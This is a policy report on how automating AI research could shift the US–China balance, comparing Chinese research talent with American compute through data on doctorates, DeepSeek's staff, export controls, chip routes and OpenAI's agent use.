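# China's Talent and America's Compute if AI Research Is Automated

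## What would it mean to automate AI research?

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. They need people who know how to improve a model, and they also need computing power (compute), which comes mainly from specialised chips. Both take years to build up. China trains more scientists and engineers than the United States, but American developers have several times as much compute as Chinese ones. Until recently, people had the ideas and wrote the programs that the chips ran. AI models now do some of this work, and some of the companies that build them intend to automate the research altogether. If they succeed, a country's supply of researchers would depend on its chips as well as its universities.

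### The work of an AI laboratory

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. According to *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, ideas that change the whole field arrive years apart. Most progress in between comes in small steps, as staff make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again.

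Each of these small projects follows roughly the same steps. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. A decision about the company's next big model comes after that.

AI research starts with an idea, for instance that a model might learn faster if it saw easy examples before hard ones. A laboratory has far more ideas than it can test, so someone has to guess which ones to try, a skill known in the field as research taste. Coming up with ideas and choosing among them takes people and almost no computing. Someone then turns the idea into code, gathers the data for the test and decides how to score the result. Before coding tools arrived, people did all of this work too.

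Running the experiment requires chips. In the simplest case, the researcher trains two small models, one with the change and one without, and waits. Larger experiments run on many machines, and people have to watch them for signs of failure and step in when something goes wrong.

People again do most of the work of interpreting the result. They have to judge whether the difference is real or luck, and whether it would hold in a bigger model. If the result looks promising, the team repeats the test at larger sizes, using more chip time with each repetition. The last step is to commit to a large training run, which can occupy many thousands of chips for weeks or months. A few senior people usually make that decision, and mistakes are most expensive at this stage.

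### One experiment and four terms

A small experiment from March 2026 shows how chips are used in automated AI research. Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, asked an AI agent to improve a small language model. An agent is a model that can edit files and run programs over many steps without waiting for a person. This one could change the small model's training code, and it had one score to improve and a fixed time limit for each attempt. *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. When Karpathy applied these changes to a somewhat larger model, it trained 11 percent faster.

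Training is the computation that sets a model's weights, and each of the 700 experiments was a short training run. Inference is the computation that runs a finished model to produce answers or carry out tasks. The agent was a finished model, so it used inference whenever it wrote code or read results. Experiment compute is the chip time used by the 700 experiments, none of which had to produce a model that anyone would use. The 20 changes are a small piece of algorithmic progress, meaning methods that get more capability from the same compute.

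In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) measure algorithmic progress by algorithmic efficiency, which they define as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches that level with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. The estimates they collect range from a 1.5-fold gain a year, for small models in the first stage of training, to a tenfold gain a year for the whole process of building a model.

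Gains of this size compound quickly. OpenAI spent about $43,000 in 2019 to train GPT-2, an early language model. In January 2026 Karpathy beat its score on a set of standard tests for about $73, according to a note that Willison (2026) reproduced. Better methods explain only part of that 600-fold fall, because the hardware also changed. The 2019 run used 32 Google chips for a week, and the 2026 run used eight much newer Nvidia chips for three hours.

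Large laboratories divide their compute in the same way, and experiments take a surprisingly large share. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10 percent of its 2024 research compute on final training runs and 90 percent on experiments, with similar ratios at Chinese companies. They found no data on how much inference goes to research.

Customers need inference too, so all these uses compete for the same chips. Companies can easily move chips from one use to another. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on a model called Astra for security reasons. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the chips assigned to one kind of training work on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in the following week, and increases for other models offset about 85 percent of the drop.

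### From assistance to full automation

AI research can be automated to different degrees. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, breaks the work of a leading laboratory into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 2, it speeds up parts of a task while a person leads the work and reviews everything. At 3, it does large parts of the task under close direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises. At 5, it does the whole task with little or no human involvement.

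AI assistance is in the lower part of that scale. Anthropic's staff used early chatbots this way, asking for short pieces of code and copying them into their own files. Under partial automation, models carry out whole tasks and people do the rest. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", its term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide when to scale up. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that by November OpenAI's agents were finishing nearly half of their two-to-four-hour research tasks without help.

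Full automation would mean a 5 on every task that progress requires, including choosing what to work on. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, notes that models of automated research usually assume two abilities, software engineering and research taste. It finds that both are improving rapidly, though the evidence for taste is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish research that AI could automate from research it has automated, because regulation or slow adoption could keep people in jobs that a model could do equally well at the same cost.

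When AI models help build better AI models, which then help build the next ones, researchers call the process recursive self-improvement. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), "self" means only that the process feeds back into itself. Researchers disagree about how much of the work AI must do before the term applies. Anthropic reserves it for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses it for the whole range, from cases where people still do almost all the work to cases where AI does all of it.

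Karpathy's experiment falls just outside Ord's range, because the agent improved a different and much weaker model. A laboratory that used such agents to improve their own next version would fall within that range but still be far from meeting Anthropic's definition. Ord's wider definition is more useful for comparing countries, because an advantage in chips could start to matter long before AI research is done entirely without people.

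Each round of improvement makes the researchers better, but the remaining ideas also get harder to find. Even under full automation, progress speeds up by itself only if the first effect outweighs the second. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate this balance using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score for the general ability of models. For progress to keep accelerating with no further growth in staff or compute, a one-point rise in the index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate the actual effect since coding agents appeared at about 9 percent, and they see signs that it is rising.

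### Researchers that run on chips

A human researcher takes decades to raise and educate, and can work for only one laboratory at a time. An automated researcher is a trained model, stored as a file of weights. A company that has one can run a thousand copies by loading the file onto more chips. Each copy uses inference compute while it works, and stops when the company needs those chips for something else. Chan and colleagues point out that copies could work in parallel, around the clock and much faster than people, as long as compute is available.

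Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought estimates in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that perhaps only dozens of top human researchers drive the biggest innovations in AI today. A company with a model as good as one of them could run thousands or millions of copies.

Ord writes the amount of AI labour as a product, L = C × A. L is the research work done by running copies of a model, C is the compute devoted to that work, and A is how efficiently the model uses that compute. If a thousand chips can run 5,000 copies, then 10,000 copies can run on two thousand chips, or on the original thousand if engineers halve the computation each copy needs.

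The formula includes the amount of labour but not talent. Ten thousand copies of a mediocre researcher may never have an idea that one excellent researcher would have. Ord also uses an observation from growth economics that twice as many researchers working at once achieve less than twice as much, because they duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate.

An experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 gives an early price for AI research labour. AI agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak model's own performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute, or roughly $22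 per agent-hour. The experiment is better evidence of what such labour costs than of its general quality, because people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

OpenAI now measures its agents' work in workdays. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices. The heaviest users had reached $23,000 a day by November, according to Udinmwen.

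An automated researcher uses inference compute to think, but testing its ideas takes experiment compute, just as testing a person's ideas does. A laboratory that used all its chips to run automated researchers would have none left for their experiments. Automation therefore requires chips for the steps people used to do, in addition to the chips that experiments already required.

### Why governments can restrict the chips

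The United States and its allies use export controls, which are rules on what companies may supply to other countries, to keep the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them out of China. They can do this because the chips and machines come from a small number of firms in cooperating countries. American companies such as Nvidia design the leading chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, and a few Dutch, Japanese and American companies make the most advanced chipmaking equipment. IFP recommends tightening the rules on both chips and equipment to extend the American lead and give the United States more time to manage the risks of automated research.

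Export controls on chips cannot limit how many engineers a Chinese university trains. While people do the research, the controls mainly limit the size and number of the models and experiments that Chinese laboratories can run, and have little effect on the supply of researchers. If researchers are copies of a model, a limit on chips also limits how many researchers a laboratory can put to work. What would then happen to a country that has many skilled people but few chips?

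## How deep is China's AI talent pool?

China produces far more science and engineering graduates than the United States, but very few of them will work on a leading AI model. Its lead shrinks when the comparison narrows to AI researchers. In 2022, American institutions still employed more authors at a top AI conference than Chinese institutions did, though many of those authors had grown up in China.

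### Graduates and doctorates

In 2020 Chinese universities awarded nearly 2 million first degrees in science and engineering, while American universities awarded fewer than 900,000, according to *America's Innovation Future at Risk Without STEM Growth* (2025) by ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank. China's population, about four times as large, explains the gap. Americans also choose these subjects less often than students in many other countries. In the US, 20 percent of graduates take a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), a lower share than in Mexico or France, according to *The Global Distribution of STEM Graduates* by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

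China also had 7 million software engineers in 2023, compared with 4 million in the United States, according to *The Weakest Link*, a report by the American AI policy advocacy group ARI.

A doctorate is closer to what an AI laboratory looks for, because it trains people to do research. China's lead in doctorates is much smaller. The US National Science Board's *STEM Talent* (2026), using OECD and Chinese government statistics, gives 53,400 science and engineering doctorates in China in 2022 and 44,700 in the United States. China had moved ahead in 2019. ITIF's 2022 counts are lower, at 50,970 and 33,820, probably because they include fewer fields. China's lead was between about 20 and 50 percent, depending on the count.

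Many writers, including ARI, quote a wider gap, with 77,000 Chinese doctorates a year to about 40,000 American ones. Those numbers are projections for 2025, not counts of degrees. *China is Fast Outpacing U.S. STEM PhD Growth* (Zwetsloot, Corrigan and colleagues, 2021) based them on enrolments at the time.

The gap narrows at this stage because American universities fill many doctoral places with foreign students. In 2024, people on temporary visas earned 61 percent of US doctorates in computer and information sciences, according to the National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026). Many of these students are Chinese. From 2020 to 2023, students from China on temporary visas earned 23,345 American doctorates across science and engineering, about 5,800 a year. The American total therefore includes thousands of people who went to school in China.

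### AI specialists and conference authors

AI specialists are harder to count. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025, more than four times as many as in India, the next country on the list. But Zeki, the company that supplied the data, does not cover China. The doctorate statistics don't help either, because they count Chinese computer science as engineering. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) found that the number of graduates with AI-relevant degrees was growing faster in China, at both bachelor's and doctoral level, but this does not establish the size of the Chinese pool.

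Published papers give a rough idea of the size of China's AI talent pool. According to Stanford HAI, researchers in China produced 17.8 percent of the world's AI papers in 2024 and researchers in the United States produced 7.3 percent, although 39 percent of papers had no identifiable country. These figures count minor and major results equally.

Leading conferences are more selective. NeurIPS, perhaps the most prestigious in AI, accepts about a fifth of submitted papers. For its Global AI Talent Tracker, the Paulson Institute sampled 675 authors from the 2019 conference and recorded where they had studied and worked. It treated the country of each author's first degree as their country of origin. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports that 29 percent of the sample came from China and 20 percent from the United States, but 59 percent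 worked at American institutions and only 11 percent at Chinese ones.

When the institute repeated the exercise with the 2022 conference, nearly half of the authors came from China. Chinese institutions employed 28 percent of the whole sample and American institutions 42 percent. The American lead at this level thus came from attracting people rather than educating them, and it had shrunk from 48 percentage points to 14 in three years.

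There seems to be no newer survey of this kind, but paper counts suggest that the gap has kept closing. At ICLR, another leading conference, American papers outnumbered Chinese ones five to one in 2021, but the numbers were almost equal by 2025, according to *We Trained China's AI Researchers*, an article in the student publication The Stanford Review. Stanford HAI found that the United States contributed to 64 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2021 and 46 of those of 2024, while China's count rose from 33 to 41.

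None of these research measures closely tracks the number of graduates. China awarded at most 50 percent more doctorates than the United States in 2022, but it produced 31 percent of the world's science and engineering articles in 2024, compared with 12 percent for the United States. American authors nonetheless did better on highly cited work in computer and information sciences in 2022, according to the National Science Board. Citations probably miss much of the best work on large models because it goes unpublished. Papers written by industry without academic partners fell from 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2022 to six in 2024, while industry's share of notable new models kept growing.

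### DeepSeek's researchers

The narrowest group is the staff of the laboratories that build leading models. For China, the best public evidence concerns DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company whose models alarmed American investors in early 2025. Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution studied the careers of all 356 people credited on its seven main papers, the latest from April 2026, and found affiliations for 271. Of these, 145, or 53.5 percent, had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions.

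There seems to be no comparable study of an American laboratory, so nobody can say which country has more people at this level. The DeepSeek figures do show that such work requires few people. Chinese universities award about 150 science and engineering doctorates a year for each person on DeepSeek's list. A company of that size is unlikely to run short of qualified applicants, although it may struggle to find exceptional ones.

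Experience in the United States is more common near the top of DeepSeek. The 80 authors who had ever held an American affiliation were the most accomplished group, averaging 4,108 citations each. Only ten of the 31 core team members who appear on all seven papers had purely Chinese careers, a much smaller share than among the authors as a whole. Most stays in America had been short. Johnston and Zegart's first study of the company, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, found that 24 percent of the authors had American ties, and that 63 percent of those had spent just one year there.

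### Who stays and who leaves

For a long time, most of China's best AI researchers left the country. MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's think tank, estimated in 2019 that about three-quarters of the 2,800 Chinese researchers with NeurIPS papers in the previous decade were working abroad. About 1,700 of them had gone to the United States.

Chinese researchers who were already established in the United States have mostly stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang looked up the 100 people in the 2019 NeurIPS sample who came from China and worked at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. The National Science Board found a similar pattern in a larger group, with 83 percent of the Chinese citizens who earned American science and engineering doctorates between 2017 and 2019 living in the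 United States in 2023.

Sheehan and Zhuang's figure is a better guide to how often researchers return than the Hoover study, though it leaves out anyone who arrived after 2019. The Hoover study seems to contradict that figure. About 70 percent of the DeepSeek authors who had moved between countries ended up in China, including most of the 13 who had spent at least five years in the United States. But Johnston and Zegart began with people who had worked on a Chinese company's models, so they were bound to find many who had gone home.

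A few returning researchers can still make a large difference. Yang Zhilin earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, went back to China in 2023 and founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. He was one of ten returnees in the sample. Of the other nine, one also founded a company, two took leading positions at large technology firms and five became professors at top universities.

The bigger change is that fewer people go to America. According to the Paulson Institute's 2022 survey, more Chinese researchers were staying in China to study and work. Chinese enrolment in American higher education peaked at 372,000 in 2019 (Simon, 2026, *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*). Major American research universities also accepted 15 percent fewer doctoral applicants for autumn 2026 than a year earlier (Miller and Smith, *New PhD Admissions Data Show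 Threat to U.S. STEM Workforce, Breakthroughs, Innovations*).

A smaller inflow of graduates from Chinese universities would hurt American laboratories more than it would have a few years ago. These graduates made up 27 percent of the top AI researchers at American institutions in the 2019 sample. By 2022 their share was 38 percent, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

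Money and chips still draw Chinese researchers to America. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published in November 2026, Dan Wang writes that they come for higher salaries, talented colleagues and access to much more compute. ARI reports that Chinese government programmes offer top recruits housing and signing bonuses of more than $400,000, while American companies have allegedly offered individual researchers up to $100 million. If compute matters as much as Wang suggests, America's strength in talent depends partly on its strength in chips. Export controls might then help American laboratories recruit, because they make ambitious research harder to do in China.

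The Chinese government has begun to make it harder for AI talent to leave the country. In March 2025 it reportedly advised AI executives not to travel to the United States, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving*. By May 2026, leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval for any trip abroad, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that some staff had to hand their passports to their employers, a practice that began at DeepSeek. Reuters could not immediately confirm the Bloomberg report.

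Such rules could keep researchers in China who would otherwise leave to work for American companies. They could also discourage Chinese researchers abroad from returning, since they might not be free to leave again. It is too early to tell which effect is larger.

### Which jobs AI could take first

ARI divides the technical staff who matter most into four groups. Research scientists come up with ideas and direct the engineers who test them. Research engineers build the software that lets a laboratory run many experiments quickly. Data centre engineers keep thousands of chips working together, and product engineers turn a finished model into something people can use. (People who label training data are a separate workforce.)

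China's large supply of graduates helps its laboratories most in hiring the three kinds of engineer, because laboratories need many of them and universities can train them in large numbers. Good research scientists are rarer, and the makeup of DeepSeek's core team suggests that Chinese companies still rely heavily on people with experience abroad for their most important work.

AI will probably take over coding first, because agents already write much of the code for experiments and a laboratory can check code by running it. Running experiments comes next. Agents can already run short tests on their own, as Karpathy's did, but people still supervise the largest and most expensive runs. Choosing research directions, which people at OpenAI still do, is likely to come last. A laboratory may need months to learn whether an idea was worth pursuing, which makes good judgement hard to measure and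 train.

If automation follows that order, it will start with the jobs where China has the most people. ARI notes that some companies already say they need fewer people to do the same amount of software work. That could reduce demand for junior engineers and make exceptional researchers more valuable, or the junior engineers could move to other useful tasks.

The first outcome would reduce China's advantage in numbers, but the country would still have talent. Its share of the best researchers has been rising, and AI would replace them last. The value of China's large engineering workforce would then depend on how well its engineers can make up for a lack of compute.

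## How large is America's compute lead?

Konstantin Pilz and Saif Khan estimate in *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* (IFP, December 2026) that the top five American AI developers have, on average, about ten times as much compute as the top five Chinese ones. They project an average of 1.37 million B300-equivalents for the American developers and 130,000 for the Chinese ones. The B300 is one of Nvidia's most powerful AI chips, and the unit expresses a mix of chips as the number of B300s that could do as many calculations per second.

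On these figures, the five Chinese developers together have 650,000 B300-equivalents, less than half as many as the average American developer. The estimate is uncertain, and Pilz and Khan's 80 percent interval runs from 6 to 1 up to 18 to 1. Smuggled chips are hard to count, and cloud companies rarely reveal who their customers are. The newsletter ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers how much of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would answer (*How Much Compute Does China Have?*).

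### Why published ratios differ

Pilz and Khan also compare whole countries. They get a ratio of 11 to 1 when they count chips by the location of the data centre, so a chip in Malaysia counts for neither country even if a Chinese company rents it. The ratio falls to 8.1 to 1 when they count by the user's home country, because chips that Chinese companies use abroad then count as Chinese.

The top-five ratio falls from about 10:1 to 6.2:1 when compute is measured by memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip moves data between its memory and its processors. During inference, when a model writes text, the chip reads the model's weights from memory over and over, so memory often limits speed more than arithmetic does. Some of China's chips are much better at moving data than at arithmetic. Nvidia's H20, designed for Chinese customers under earlier export rules, has fast memory but only about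 15 percent of the H200's arithmetic power. According to ChinaTalk, the H20 is arguably better at inference than the H100, which has several times its arithmetic power. Automated researchers run on inference, so the 6.2:1 ratio may be a better guide to how many each side could run, while the 10:1 ratio is more relevant to training.

The smallest published ratio comes from counting chips without regard to their power. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, forecast that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips by the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, a ratio of about three to one. Counting chips this way treats an H20 as equal to the best American chip. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which together have the throughput of only 224,000 H100s. CSIS acknowledged that the gap in computing power was larger than the gap in numbers.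 Its forecast also left out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Most estimates put America's total computing power at 5 to 10 times China's. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that America had 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China had 15 percent, a ratio of 5 to 1. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives shares of 77 and 12 percent, or 6.4 to 1, although its text rounds the American advantage up to "roughly 10 times". Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency in November 2026, put the advantage at about seven times.

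The ratio is much higher when measured by ownership. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) reports that China was projected to own less than 5 percent as much compute as the United States in 2026, a ratio of more than 20 to 1. American companies own many of the chips that Chinese companies rent, so the US total includes compute that Chinese laboratories may be using.

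The gap in production is even larger. IFP estimates that the United States produces 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, counting chips that American companies design and mostly have made in Taiwan. In testimony published by the Hudson Institute, David Feith cites IFP figures for 2026 that put the United States at 6.89 million B300-equivalents and Huawei, China's leading AI chip company, at between 62,000 and 160,000. Many of the American chips go to buyers in other countries, including some in China.

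Production matters because the total stock of chips is growing fast. Nvidia's B200, the B300's immediate predecessor, has about 2.5 times the throughput of an H100. If a B300 counts for at least as much, American production in 2026 equals at least 17 million H100s. King estimates from Epoch AI data that all the AI chips sold from 2022 to the end of 2025 amount to about 20 million H100-equivalents. A country that stopped getting new chips would fall behind within a year or two, however many it had bought before.

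Spending offers a rough check that doesn't require counting chips. Brookings reports that Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. That is about $18 billion a year for Alibaba and an average of $160 billion for each American company, or 9 to 1. The comparison is loose because the American companies' capital budgets also cover buildings and computing unrelated to AI. The AI Futures Project found that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much on chips as American ones in 2025, and estimated that export controls made compute about 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies. If so, American companies were adding compute about six times as fast.

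### How Chinese companies get their chips

American producers make 50 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese producers, but America can use only about 10 times as much as China. IFP attributes the difference to four ways China gets American or Taiwanese technology: approved sales, smuggling, chips that foreign factories make for Chinese intermediaries, and cloud rental. Chinese companies also design and make their own chips.

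ChinaTalk tried to measure these routes in the first half of 2026 by adding up every chip it could trace. Its figures are in H100-equivalents, so they must be divided by roughly 2.5 to compare them with Pilz and Khan's. The shares in the last column are calculated from its central estimates.

| Route | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
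| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 16% |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 100% |

The total is about a seventh of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide. Nick Corvino, also at ChinaTalk, separately estimated how much compute China would need to train its models and serve their users, and got almost the same number. The agreement is reassuring, but ChinaTalk expects the total to be right only to within an order of magnitude.

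Legal imports are the easiest to count because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's A100, one of its best chips at the time, until the United States restricted it in October 2022. Nvidia then sold them the A800 and H800, which did arithmetic about as fast as the originals but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. The United States banned those a year later, and Nvidia sold the H20 until April 2025. H20s make up almost half of the legal total by throughput and would make up more by memory bandwidth. ChinaTalk did not include the more powerful H200s that the United States has since allowed Nvidia to sell, because it could not confirm the orders.

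The table has no separate row for chips made abroad through intermediaries because they are probably already in the Chinese total. RAND reports that TSMC made about 3 million dies, the pieces of silicon that do a chip's computing, for a Chinese company acting for Huawei. Huawei used them in its Ascend 910B and 910C, and RAND estimates that they are equivalent to about 1 million H100s. ChinaTalk counts 600,000 of the 910B and 650,000 of the 910C, and classes both as domestic. A 910C contains two dies, so these chips would need about 1.9 million, fewer than TSMC supplied. Some of their dies surely came from Chinese factories, but adding RAND's 1 million to ChinaTalk's total would still count many chips twice. China's own manufacturing has also clearly contributed less than the table suggests.

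Smuggling estimates depend on court cases and journalism. For 2024, ChinaTalk used a median estimate of 140,000 chips from the Washington think tank CNAS, which gave a range from 17,500 to 780,000. For 2025, ChinaTalk ran its own simulation, which repeated the calculation 200,000 times with different plausible values for each unknown, and got a median of 312,000 H100-equivalents. The median had been 240,000 before news broke that executives at the server maker Supermicro had allegedly plotted to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. That one case raised the estimate by 30 percent, and there may well be others that nobody has found.

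Smugglers have to get chips out of the legitimate supply chain and then sell them in China, so Epoch AI limits this problem by estimating the number of smuggled chips twice, once from evidence of diversion and once from evidence of resale. Smuggled chips may also be less useful than the same number of legally bought chips, because Nvidia will not repair them and a large cluster needs constant maintenance.

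Remote access is the largest route and the hardest to measure. A Chinese company that rents chips in another country never imports them, and until recently American rules generally allowed this. King could only set very wide limits. She started with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022, then removed sales to China, sales to companies that do not rent out computing, and chips set aside for leading American laboratories. After further adjustments, about 9 million remained that Chinese customers could in theory have rented. Based on press reports and company statements, they probably rented about 670,000. She considers the lower figure more realistic, and it is fairly close to ChinaTalk's.

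The best-known case involves Moonshot AI. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's top technology official, wrote that Moonshot had acquired servers containing Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", as Chiacu reported for Reuters. The GB300 combines B300 processors with a conventional one. IFP's account is more definite. It says the White House asserted that Moonshot trained Kimi K3, then the best Chinese model, on GB300s it accessed through cloud services in Thailand.

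If Moonshot rented the GB300s from a Thai data centre, they count as remote access, but if it acquired the servers through a front company, the case looks more like smuggling. The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3* described the statement as an accusation that Moonshot had broken export controls, which fits smuggling better. Either way, a Chinese laboratory apparently had access to some of the best American chips without bringing them into China.

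If Kratsios is right, the case is also evidence that Chinese companies can train models abroad. A company's engineers can be thousands of kilometres away because the chips in a training cluster mainly need to communicate quickly with each other, though ChinaTalk thought that delays in sending data over long distances would probably prevent training abroad on a large scale. TechSpot, citing the Financial Times, reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were already training their latest models in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia.

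Chinese companies may now find it harder to rent chips overseas. In November 2026 the United States introduced a rule against Chinese remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Later that month Asian data centres were looking for American customers and the price of renting a B300 was falling, according to *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026). If Chinese companies lost all their rented chips and replaced none, ChinaTalk's total would fall by more than a third.

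### Why one large project can matter more than the total

Compute varies widely between laboratories in the same country. In 2025 the AI Futures Project estimated that Google had about 15 percent of the world's advanced AI compute, some of which it used for other purposes, that OpenAI had between 5 and 10 percent, and that DeepSeek had barely 1 percent. ByteDance, whose Seed laboratory builds its models, probably has far more than DeepSeek. The cluster ByteDance uses in Johor, Malaysia, with the American company Oracle was the biggest uncertainty in ChinaTalk's estimate of remote access. The average of 130,000 B300-equivalents for the top five is therefore a poor guide to how much compute DeepSeek can use.

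DeepSeek's success with such a small share of the world's compute shows that a company does not need a large share to build a competitive model. It does need enough compute in one place. Two rival companies with 50,000 chips each cannot train a model that requires 100,000 unless they work together, so ten medium-sized laboratories may achieve less at the frontier than one large one. CSIS concludes that the national total is the wrong measure, and that China only has to give one laboratory enough compute to match its American rivals. It judged that China already had enough chips to equal the largest American training cluster of the time, which had about 100,000.

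RAND agrees that China can produce individual models this way but thinks total compute still matters. It compares compute to factory equipment. A company with fewer production lines can still make one excellent product, but it cannot make many products or try out many new ones. Likewise, a country with less compute can support fewer leading laboratories, run fewer experiments and serve fewer customers.

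For automated research, the most useful measure is the total compute that a single laboratory controls, which lies between the largest training cluster and the national total. Most research compute goes to experiments, so a laboratory that needed all its chips to match one American training run could run few automated researchers and test few of their ideas. The Chinese government could increase a laboratory's total by combining several companies' chips.

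The AI Futures Project worked through such a case in 2025. It started with the United States holding 75 percent of the world's compute and China 15 percent, and expected these shares to stay about the same through 2027. In its scenario, China begins to concentrate its compute in 2026 and soon has two-thirds of it, or 10 percent of the world total, in one national project. American companies remain separate, and the largest has between 15 and 20 percent. That company has only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese project, although the United States as a whole still has five times as much as China. The group forecast that China would be three to six months behind.

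The scenario was deliberately favourable to China. It assumed that the United States would keep enforcing its export controls poorly and that American companies would barely combine their compute, while China would combine almost all of its own within about a year. The AI Futures Project expected a larger American lead if any of these assumptions proved wrong.

The 2026 estimates make pooling look less effective. If the American share is still 75 percent but the ratio between the countries is Pilz and Khan's 8.1 to 1 instead of 5 to 1, China's share is about 9 percent. A Chinese project with two-thirds of that would have about 6 percent of the world's compute, and an American leader with 15 to 20 percent would have between 2.4 and 3.2 times as much. Part of the change may come from different counting methods, since different groups produced the 2025 and 2026 ratios.

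Pilz and Khan's figures for individual developers give a similar result. If China merged its top five developers, the new project would have 650,000 B300-equivalents, and the average member of the American top five would have about twice as much. The largest American developer would probably be further ahead. Even so, a merger would reduce the disadvantage of China's leading laboratory from a factor of around 10 to a factor between 2 and 3, and few other measures could narrow the gap so quickly.

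China would struggle to carry out such a merger. More than a third of the compute in ChinaTalk's estimate is in other countries, where Beijing cannot simply take it over. The rest includes chips from Nvidia, Huawei and several smaller Chinese companies, which do not easily work together. Alibaba and ByteDance would also have to give up chips they now use to serve customers.

The government has some experience of sharing compute. Since 2022 it has been building the National Unified Computing Power Network, which is meant to connect data centres across the country. The network's target for 2025 was 300 exaflops, or 300 billion billion calculations per second. At CSIS's rate of 4 petaflops per H100, that equals about 75,000 H100s, a small part of China's total. Sharing spare capacity among many users is also much less ambitious than taking most of the country's best chips for a single project.

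If the top five American developers responded by combining their own compute, they would have nearly 7 million B300-equivalents, and the American lead over a merged Chinese project would return to about 10 to 1. Competition law and commercial rivalry make this unlikely in normal times, but a Chinese national project might persuade Americans to try it.

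## How far has AI research been automated in each country?

AI agents at OpenAI now work more hours than its researchers, and Anthropic appears to be improving its models about twice as fast as it did before late 2025, mostly because of AI. Chinese laboratories also use AI to write code and speed up their software, but there seems to be no public measurement of how much faster this has made any of them.

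### Tasks finished at OpenAI

OpenAI tracks how often its agents complete the tasks researchers give them, and groups the tasks by how long they would take a person. In October 2026, agents finished 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour tasks without help, up from 23 percent in March, OpenAI reported in November. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at checking training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex jobs that involved writing inference code, the software that runs finished models, according to Udinmwen.

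Longer tasks usually need a person's help. OpenAI reported in September that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully over the previous six months. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. But agents have taken over a lot of troubleshooting. Several teams used to hold office hours to help colleagues with broken experiments, and one has stopped because so few people came.

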